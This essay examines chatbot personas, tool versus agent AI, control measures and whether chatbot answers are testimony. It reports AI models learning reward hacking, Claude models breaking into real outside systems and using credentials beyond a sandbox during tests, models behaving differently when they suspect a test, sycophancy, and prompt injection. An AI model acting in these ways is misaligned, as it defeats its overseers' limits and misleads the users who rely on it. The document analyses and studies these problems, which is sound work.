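Chatbots also make mistakes that few people would make. Some that can solve much harder problems have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, denied it at the start of its reply, then apologised and confirmed it again.

If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50 °C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues think a model that miscounts the letters in a word is like the novelist who didn't know better, so they attribute the mistake to the model rather than to the character it portrays. A mistake would count against their theory only if the words served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying a coded message.

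This defence could excuse almost any mistake, so it needs a test. If the author is at fault, every character should make the same error. Researchers could put the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 into a teacher's notes, a conversation between carpenters and a chat with the Assistant. An error in all three would suggest a general weakness in the model, while an error only in the Assistant's replies would suggest something that post-training had added to the Assistant.

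The defence is weaker for 3 + 5, because the model had just worked out the right answer. Marks and colleagues trace this mistake to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They suggest that the model portrays the Assistant as both knowledgeable and suspicious of a trick question, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That is possible, but the bias alone describes the evidence just as well, without assuming that the model is playing a character.

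### Predictions made in advance

Because the theory makes so many allowances, correct predictions would support it more than explanations of known results do. A company that wants its chatbot to keep its standing instructions private could train it either to deny having any or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to deny them will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one each way, and comparing their honesty on unrelated questions. If both were equally honest, the theory would be much less appealing.

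*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related prediction. The researchers reasoned that the default Assistant influences every role a model plays, so a habit learned in a role close to the default should spread further than one learned in a distant role. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 instructions. Before training, they measured how far the activations under each instruction were from those of the default Assistant.

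Habits learned under more distant instructions did tend to stay more confined to those instructions. The average correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The researchers then trained the model to answer under a "playful" instruction just as it answered by default, and afterwards taught it sycophancy under that instruction. Sycophancy was 5.6 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step.

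Other results fit the conditioning account less well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave it in others. Across models and training settings, the rate of unsafe medical advice predicted the rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice very closely. But the relationship changed when they trained only some layers of the network. Once the model had learned the behaviour well, training the last three layers generally spread unsafe behaviour less than training the first three. Because the training examples were the same, they gave the same evidence about the Assistant, and the conditioning rule does not explain the difference. Sycophancy, however, spread almost fully whichever layers they trained.

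Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They confirmed that individual persona features can make a good model misbehave, at rates of up to 62%, and can bring a misaligned one nearly back to normal. But training on text whose meaning was related to such personas was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also mattered. If training worked purely by identifying the author's character, what the text shows about that character should matter more than its layout.

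### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Even if the Assistant is a character, the model that produces it might have aims of its own. On one view, it does, and it could make the Assistant serve them, much as an actor could make Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. People often draw such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims, so any aims that users encounter are the Assistant's.

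Marks and colleagues also consider possibilities between these two. In one, a simple mechanism they call a router switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth about what he knows, but the user would still get a false impression. The model might also be writing a story in which a helpful assistant eventually turns bad, although the Assistant itself has no such plan.

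When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. A hidden agent with steady aims would probably not do that, so the result is some evidence against the more extreme versions of the shoggoth view.

Another experiment counts against the view that the model is purely an operating system. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model then has to continue the user's message by reporting how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote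 as the user.

Dumas suggests in a LessWrong post that the Assistant has gained some power over the simulator that runs it. Marks and colleagues say the result also fits a shoggoth with the same preferences, a story that tends to turn out as the Assistant prefers, or traits of the Assistant carrying over to other characters. They don't think their observations settle the matter. For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, a simple router is a more pressing worry than a shoggoth, because it could mislead people without any character intending to.

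### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results instead of giving it examples to imitate. Networks that started with random weights and were trained this way have mastered chess and Go with no human games to copy, so purposeful behaviour doesn't have to come from a simulated character. As developers reward language models more heavily for solving problems, the Assistant character might account for less of the models' behaviour.

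Moderate amounts of reinforcement learning may still work by selecting characters. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which a program checks only the final answer. In the mathematical ideal, this training multiplies the weight of every line of reasoning that ends correctly by the same factor, e^(1/β), where β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose half of a model's solutions read like a young child's and are right 10% of the time, while the other half read like a mathematician's and are right 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the childlike share falls from 50% to about 21%. The mathematician's style gains share only because it goes with right answers. Consistent with this, judges found a model trained on such rewards less convincing when it played a kindergartener.

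A reward meant for one character can affect others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had been training a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that favoured answers mentioning such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to other personalities. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, explains that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays in the setting where it earned the reward.

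Zhao and colleagues found that more serious habits spread too. In their reinforcement learning experiments, models learned reward hacking (earning the reward by a trick instead of doing the task) and did it 42 to 55% of the time. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from a reference persona, the rate fell to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, without losing the gains in accuracy. Personas evidently still had a strong influence in that setting.

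Critics expect this to change as training intensifies. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on superintelligent AI, points out that a model can reason by producing several answers, writing "wait" between them and picking the best. Little of this depends on a character, although the character may affect which answers come up and which one the model picks. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the persona account fails completely under strong reinforcement learning, because training favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not any person would do it. Its main evidence is that the written reasoning of heavily trained models can become harder for people to read. It offers no experiment of its own and leaves open where the change happens and how to measure it.

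Marks and colleagues think the critics could turn out to be right. They had the impression that the Assistant did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this. Even now, asking what the character would say doesn't explain everything a system does. The character might explain why the system attempts a proof and how it presents one, but the proof works because of the system's mathematical ability.

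### Relying on a character's answer

If an answer is what a certain character would say, anything that changes the character can change the answer. Telling a chatbot to act as a careful expert may help, but its default persona limits how much this helps. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests and then instructed it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model, given the same instruction, accepted none.

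Flattery is a more ordinary problem. The *CS 224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within four days because the model agreed with users even when they were obviously wrong. If the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones even slightly, training favours agreeable characters, just as it favoured the mathematician. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* suggests that developers could monitor the sycophancy vector during conversations and warn users when it is highly active. Without such a warning, users can at least avoid revealing which answer they hope for.

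A long conversation can also change which persona answers. Marks and colleagues report that some conversations, including emotional ones, can move a model away from the Assistant's usual position on the axis, and that it behaves less like the Assistant as it drifts. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) found the opposite drift in models given a persona, which became more like their ordinary selves as a dialogue went on, especially when they also had a task to do. Someone who asks for a harsh critic at the start of a long editing session may therefore be getting the ordinary, friendlier Assistant by the end. Asking the question again in neutral words in a new conversation would show whether the answer depended on what came before.

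A character can sincerely say something false. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may state that the luminiferous aether carries light waves, which a scientist could honestly have believed then. Some philosophers treat everything a chatbot says as make-believe of this kind. The Assistant is a more useful character to question than Darwin because it is supposed to have modern knowledge. But it can only draw on what the model has retained or looked up, so even an honest Assistant will give a wrong founding year if the model produces one.

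Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They trained a simple classifier called a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. Training it on 300 examples of a figure's answers made it speak in character almost perfectly, but raised the scores of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, raised them by 0.124. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. These scores are only a rough guide to what a model "believes", because the probe may respond to something close to truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds.

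They also challenged the models by asking whether they were sure and saying that many experts disagreed. The model trained only on a figure's answers defended that figure's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, while the more thoroughly trained one did so 62.3% of the time, though the beliefs were equally false in both cases. A chatbot may therefore stand by an answer under questioning only because of how its developers trained the character.

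## Is it a tool or an agent?

A tool serves whatever purpose its user has. A hammer, for example, can drive a nail or break a window. An agent pursues an outcome by choosing actions likely to bring it about and changing them when circumstances change.

Suppose a woman in Seville has to be in Madrid by ten on Monday morning and wants to spend no more than €100. A route planner compares trains, coaches and flights and shows her the best option. She can reject it before paying if it leaves too early or the connection looks too tight. A booking system acts on the same request. It picks a train and pays with her card, and if the train sells out during the payment, it picks another. Both systems may run the same model and make the same comparison, but a mistake by the booking system can cost her money before she sees it.

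Farrell and colleagues regard large models as cultural technologies and deny that they are agents. Persona theorists disagree about whether a chatbot's aims belong to the Assistant persona or to the model behind it. Someone who finds an unexpected charge on her card doesn't need to settle either question, because what matters to her is what the deployed system does.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had overlooked a safer design. He thought that much more intelligent software could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves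 the user to follow it, change it or ignore it.

He described the difference as two programs with the same first step:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- An agent calculates which action would maximise the quantity, and then carries it out.

For the traveller, the quantity might be her chance of arriving by ten for under €100. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to write a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. A tool might misinterpret a question, but it would have no goal that tricking the user could advance. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them, and people could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that this worked.

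Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that showing a plan to a user is harder than it sounds. The chess program Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program therefore has to select what to show the user, and its programmers need a standard for choosing well. Even a route planner could go wrong. If its programmers score it by whether its predictions come true, it can score perfectly by predicting that a traveller will miss her meeting, if she then stays at home. If they score it by whether she arrives on time, it may do better by giving a departure time ten minutes too early than by giving the true one.

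Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out of decisions wherever consulting them is more trouble than it is worth.

The systems of 2026 support parts of both positions. As Karnofsky said, execution can be a separate step, since a product can stop for approval before it pays for a ticket or runs a command. But he also expected a tool to show its reasoning transparently, and a language model has no list of scored actions to display. The explanation it writes may be false, as Claude's explanation of how it did addition was. The problem Yudkowsky described has also appeared, although nobody wrote a formula about users' beliefs. Developers rewarded answers that people rated highly, and one version of GPT-4o became so agreeable that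 OpenAI withdrew it.

### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems into four types in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions, such as which train to take. A genie carries out a command, such as booking the train, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, and might manage a company's travel for years without further orders. A tool is software that is not designed to pursue goals.

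Bostrom doubted that tools would be as safe as they sound, because a powerful search can find solutions its designers never considered. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search produced a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

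One model can now fill several of these roles. It is an oracle when it answers a question in a chat, and a genie when it repairs a program and stops. A system left to run a small shop for months is closer to a sovereign, though with a narrow mandate. Bostrom's types therefore describe the instructions and permissions people give a system better than they describe different machines. His warning about search still applies, because models that learn reward hacking meet the stated criterion in a way their designers did not intend, as the radio circuit did.

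### Economic pressure and bounded services

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would turn tools into agents. An agent saves the time a tool spends waiting for a person. It can also become better at finding answers, because it can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to keep working. For example, a travel planner that can query the railway's website may find that engineering works have closed the line and then look for coaches, while one limited to a stored timetable may recommend a train that isn't running. So even a customer who only wants an answer has a reason to prefer a system with some agency.

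Events have largely supported Gwern's argument. AI companies sell agents that write and test code for hours, and search products use what they read on one page to choose the next. He later added that agency tends to emerge in capable models without anyone building it in, which makes it harder to keep tools separate from agents. But his economic argument is about what sells, and customers can still accept agency for one part of a job and refuse it for another, as the traveller may when letting a system search freely but not pay.

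*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) accepts that AI might come to outperform people at every task, but denies that this requires a single agent with far-reaching goals. Developers could supply an ever wider range of services, including the service of developing new ones, and agents would be one kind of product among them. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns another, and then stops. Knowing more history and chemistry would help it translate better, but would give it no reason to plan beyond the text in front of it.

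Drexler also answers the worry about manipulative advice by distinguishing between optimising advice for results and optimising it for results conditional on what the client does. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the train would get the traveller to Madrid on time in 90% of cases and the coach in 60%. After an honest description of both, she is equally likely to take either, so her chance of arriving on time is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. If the planner frightened her with exaggerations about coaches, she would always take the train, and her chance would rise to 90%. Developers who reward the planner whenever she arrives on time are therefore rewarding exaggeration. If they instead reward it for estimating both chances accurately, influencing her choice does not increase its reward. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

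He was right that a system with broad knowledge can still have a bounded job. But he pictured developers optimising a system for each task, whereas today a company can get a translator by instructing a general model to translate. Only that instruction then limits the model to translating, and it can fail. If the text to be translated contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, a model with access to email may follow it. Engineers call this weakness prompt injection. The company can restore the limit by removing the model's access to email, which a translator doesn't need.

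### What agency adds to the question of trust

Before relying on the route planner, the traveller needs to know whether it works, which depends partly on whether its timetables are up to date. With the booking system, she also needs to know what outcome it is pursuing and whether it stays within limits.

These can fail separately. The system might get her to Madrid by ten for €60 by buying a non-refundable ticket with a four-minute change of trains. It would have done what she asked, but she had left out something she cared about. Or it might find that every seat under €100 has gone and spend €180 on her employer's card, which is also saved in the browser. It would then have pursued the outcome she wanted but ignored a limit she had set.

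Errors that serve an aim add up in a way that random errors don't. If a trip planner misjudges fares by a few euros in either direction, the errors roughly cancel over a hundred trips. But if a booking system favours tickets that earn its maker a commission, and each costs €5 more than necessary, a traveller loses €500 over the same hundred trips. A more capable system with that aim would be worse for her, because it would be better at finding such tickets and making them look reasonable.

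Anthropic reported a failure to respect limits in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Some Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Judged as tools, the models worked, because they did what the test required. The people who set up the tests also made a serious mistake, so the incidents are evidence about their precautions as well as about the models.

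### Systems that suspect a test

People who calibrate an instrument assume that it will behave in use as it did under test. A thermometer in melting ice can't respond to being tested, so its owner never has to consider whether it would behave differently outside the test.

This assumption has failed before for artifacts with no aims of their own. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had written to recognise laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution until the test was over. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of how people test AI and test scenarios often look artificial.

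Suppose a model breaks a rule at rate *a* when it takes itself to be in a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, the overall rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Let *a*, the rate when the model suspects a test, be 1%, and *b*, the rate when it doesn't, be 10%. If the model suspects a test nine times in ten in the laboratory, testers will measure 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it suspects a test only one time in ten when customers use it, the rate for customers will be 9.1%. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 1.9% more precisely.

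According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

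The drop from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the new model respects limits better, recognises tests better, or both. A model that voices suspicion might have acted the same way without it, since *a* and *b* may be equal. Researchers can look for a difference by making tests more realistic, monitoring real use, or intervening inside the network. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some trials.

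A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of factual knowledge. Detecting a test can't help a model produce a school's founding year that it hasn't retained, although it might make the model decline more readily or take more care. A good score on such a test is therefore better evidence about ordinary use than good conduct in a sandbox.

### Ways of keeping agents under control

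In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, which they think requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than laboratories produce them. They also argue that developers can't make a model safe in isolation. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, usually has no information showing whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster. Much of the protection therefore has to come from measures outside the model, such as restricted access, monitoring, audits and fail-safes.

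The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute "AI as Normal Technology", because the paper's argument for slow change is mainly about adoption. The cybersecurity incidents are harder to classify. A misconfigured network is an ordinary fault, and ordinary precautions would have prevented the harm. But most ordinary programs, given an internet connection by mistake, would have done nothing with it. The paper is therefore more useful for deciding where to put controls than for describing the systems those controls have to contain.

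Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reaches similar practical conclusions from a less reassuring comparison. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) says companies should treat models as they treat powerful insiders. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are malicious. He wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. Security engineers have held since the 1970s that no program should be able to bypass its own permissions or alter whatever enforces them. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

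For the traveller, this means asking her bank to cap the card at €100 instead of relying on the booking system to stay within that limit, and checking the bank's record of the payment as well as the system's own account. Nadella is wary of using one model to monitor another, because a company can end up with black boxes inside black boxes. He still recommends that models test each other, provided no model verifies its own work.

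Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of giving models the right aims. A company could also follow all his advice and still receive false answers from a well-contained model, because a permission check that can stop a €180 payment can't detect that a departure time is wrong.

Microsoft is also trying to influence the aims of the models it builds. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that the company published for them on 14 September. Under the draft, AI must always be subordinate to people. Models may not resist correction or shutdown, widen the goals that operators give them, or hide their actions. If a model delegates work to a subordinate system, that system must operate under limits at least as strict. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model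 must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a booking system told to find a seat under €100 would have to book nothing if there were none.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models runs to 37 pages (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). A calculator needs no such rules because it has no goals to widen. Microsoft is in effect planning to build agents and train them to be as obedient as tools. It had not yet used the draft in training when the draft appeared, and Gibson reports that a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows what Microsoft intends, but it is not yet a reason to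 rely on any of the company's models.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build AI without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting in the world or trying to please people. One part would generate theories about the data, and the other would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Asked about the train, it would give the chance of arriving by ten and would have no goal that depended on whether the traveller took it, much as in Drexler's second way of rewarding a planner.

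The same system could act as a guardrail for agents. Before the booking system paid €180 with the employer's card, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the payment was harmful or broke a rule, and would block it if the probability was above a set threshold. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million to develop the idea. The leading commercial systems of 2026 have instead become more agentic. If Gwern is right that agents find better answers because they can choose what to investigate, a Scientist AI will be at a disadvantage in competing with them. It would have an easier job as a guardrail, because it would only have to judge actions that an agent had already proposed.

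### Using an agent as an instrument

An agent can also be an instrument. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that many AI systems are agents in an undemanding sense. They have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, represents the position on the board, aims for a winning one and chooses moves accordingly. The booking system also qualifies, since it keeps acting until the traveller has a ticket. Köhler calls such systems minimal agents and assumes that, like animals and young children, they can't be morally responsible for what they do.

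Some philosophers worry that when a minimal agent causes harm, nobody is responsible, because the machine can't be and the people didn't control or foresee what it did. Sven Nyholm answered that a self-driving car and its supervisor act together, like an adult and a child robbing a bank, where the child does most of the work and the adult is to blame. Köhler agrees about who is to blame but thinks there is a simpler explanation, which is that the passenger is just using the car. Acting together requires a shared intention, and a car can do its job without intending that it and its passenger go home together.

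People already use minimal agents in this way when they ride horses or keep guard dogs, and established standards apply. Someone who sells a guard dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure its owner can control it, and explain the risks. The owner must learn about those risks and protect bystanders. Köhler applies the same standards to AI, but more strictly, because designers and users have more control over a machine than over an animal.

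Suppose a booking system buys a ticket to Grenada, in the Caribbean, for a customer who wanted to go to Granada, in Spain. Human booking agents have made the same mistake. The system's maker is responsible if it knew that the system confused similar names and neither fixed the problem nor warned anyone. The customer is partly responsible if she read a warning about the problem and still turned off the confirmation request. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler would call the mistake an accident for which nobody is to blame, as with other instruments.

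On this account, a machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse the people who use it. Nobody can predict a strong chess engine's moves, which is fine because the moves can't hurt anyone. But sending an armed robot into battle without being able to predict what it will do is reckless, and whoever chose to send it is responsible for the result.

Köhler's claim about control is more convincing for makers than for customers. People have kept dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well how they behave, but a company may replace the model behind a booking system next month without the customer noticing. That puts more of the duty on the company that made the change. Nadella emphasises that businesses that deploy models are responsible for what the models do on their behalf, whatever assurances the provider gives.

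Detection dogs also show what can happen when people treat an agent's behaviour as an instrument reading. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues told 18 dog handlers that rooms might contain drugs or explosives, then had them search the rooms with their dogs. The rooms contained neither, but the handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches, and the alerts tended to be where a paper marker had led them to expect a scent. The dogs may have been responding to their handlers, or the handlers may have seen what they expected to see. Either way, an alert's reliability depended on the handler as well as the dog, so testing the dog's nose alone would not have measured it.

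## Are its answers readings or testimony?

A driver can learn that her tank is half full by looking at the fuel gauge or by asking her brother, who borrowed the car last night. She forms the same belief either way, but for different reasons. She can believe the gauge because the fuel level moves the needle, whereas her brother gives her his word. She can ask him whether he looked, and she can blame him if he made it up and she runs out of petrol. If the gauge sticks, she can blame only the people who made or serviced it.

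Philosophers call a belief that a driver gets from a gauge instrument-based, and one she gets from her brother testimony-based. A chatbot's answer comes from a machine, as a gauge reading does, but it is a sentence, and a user can question it much as the driver can question her brother.

### Technology-based belief and AI-testimony

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) sets out Ernest Sosa's well-known account of instrument-based belief. On this account, a reading justifies a belief only if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has some ground for assuming so, such as having seen it work before or having heard that it works. According to Sanford Goldberg, a speaker differs from an instrument in that other people can judge a speaker's rationality and responsibility. When a computer gives false information, they blame the programmer or the way someone used the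 program.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) argues that neither category fits a chatbot. Theories of instruments deal with signs such as a needle or a light, and explain little about the content of a sentence. Theories of testimony assume a human speaker who intends to tell someone something, and whom others can trust and hold to standards. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn from them.

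The objection about instruments is the weaker one. A fuel gauge measures only fuel, whereas a chatbot may be right about Seville and wrong about a nearby village. But Sosa's test is whether an instrument is reliable in the situation at hand, and a user can apply that test to each kind of question.

Freiman at first proposed a third category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from machines that use natural language. The source is not human, as with an instrument, but the output is a sentence, as with testimony. Iizuka objects that this was only a rough sketch, with no account of when such beliefs are justified. Freiman's later concept, AI-testimony, has three conditions:

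- The output states something, or people can infer a statement from it.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as she would experience hearing the same thing from a person.

A phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother doesn't meet the condition about who generated the content, because the brother chose the words. In Freiman's example of a system that does meet it, a virtual assistant drew on official data to report that people had received 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Freiman accepts that such a system has no intentions and can't be responsible for what it produces. The responsibility belongs to the people and institutions behind the system, though Freiman leaves open how they should divide it.

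According to Freiman's full definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the statement is true. This is too generous because it counts belief in a lucky guess as knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday wrongly three times, but if a guess had happened to be right, a reader who believed it would have met every condition without knowing the date. The definition identifies a kind of source, but a user still needs to work out when to believe it.

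Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new concepts of this sort help much. Bell would keep the ordinary concept of testimony for people and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists reason from an analogy. The value of the analogy depends on the question. Someone can compare a chatbot's record on tax law with an accountant's, but the accountant, unlike the chatbot, can lose a licence.

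### Taking an answer at face value

For Iizuka, the user's attitude to a source matters more than what kind of thing the source is. Someone who keeps his clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and sees that it shows 1:55, believes it is 1:45. He treats the clock as something that responds regularly to the time, and works out for himself what to believe. People can treat speakers this way too, learning from what they say without believing it. According to a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares shortly before the Great Depression, and decided to sell his own.

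Iizuka distinguishes between treating a source as a testifier, which means taking its words at face value, and treating it as an instrument. When ChatGPT translated philosophical texts into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with a word for losing, or for losing a lawsuit. A translator who has noticed this can put in the right word each time. A source used this way has to be stable, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Similarly, a clock that is always ten minutes fast is usable, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is not.

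Someone who takes answers at face value can still reject those that look wrong. Suppose a share *a* of a chatbot's answers are true, and the user judges any answer correctly, whether true or false, with probability *b*. The share of true answers among those she believes is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

In Iizuka's example, 60% of a chatbot's answers are true (*a*), and a user judges correctly whether an answer is true 90% of the time (*b*). Out of 100 answers, the user accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 93% of what she believes is true. If she judges no better than chance, she accepts 30 true answers and 20 false ones, so 60% of what she believes is true, the same share as among the chatbot's answers. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject, which is when *b* is likely to be low. Iizuka adds that people may have learned to spot signs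 that another person is wrong, and a chatbot may not show the same signs.

A chatbot is easier to treat as an instrument than a person is. Users can ask it the same question ten times in slightly different words, which would be rude to do to a colleague, and millions of them can compare notes on its mistakes. But when a company replaces the model, what users have learned about its quirks may no longer apply.

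### Learning from make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) starts from a puzzle about meaning. Some philosophers think words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, others only if the speaker is following conventions, and others only if the words have the right causal links to the world. Mallory thinks existing chatbots meet none of these conditions, which would make their output meaningless, yet people learn from it.

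Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is speaking. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to its imitation psychotherapist. He concluded that the program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory suggests that she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

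People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot and so learn where the town is. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board and learn nothing, because nothing connects the letters to the facts. Mallory compares chatbots with pocket calculators, whose users rely on a systematic match between the display and the correct sum. So make-believe may explain how a user understands an answer, but her reason for believing it is still the same kind she would have for believing an instrument's reading.

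A chatbot can also play the game well while misinforming its user. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world and still useful. If a chatbot playing a tour guide invents a legend about a tower in Seville, the false legend suits the character and may entertain the tourists.

### Text with nobody behind it

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that readers care about the thinking behind words as well as the words. When people assert something in public, they stake some of their reputation on it. Others can ask them to explain, and keep track of how often they are right on each subject.

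Readers also want to trace claims to their origin. In the essay's example, David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that she is a cheat. He seems to have two witnesses until he learns that both are relying on Eve. A chatbot's summary of what people think of Alice could easily hide their shared source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* makes the related prediction that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say more consistently than who said it or what counts against it. A model's answers would then contain traces of testimony, but the model would not have the standing of a witness.

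Several commenters on the LessWrong essay objected that models do look things up, test ideas and correct themselves when they work on a hard task. That is a fair reply to the essay's claim that the text isn't based on any investigation, but the model still has no reputation to lose.

Another commenter compared two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes a famous mathematical conjecture, and readers can easily check it. The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, collected from Vietnam War veterans. If a language model turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. Whether text is testimony therefore matters most when a claim depends on someone having been there and the reader has no other way to check it.

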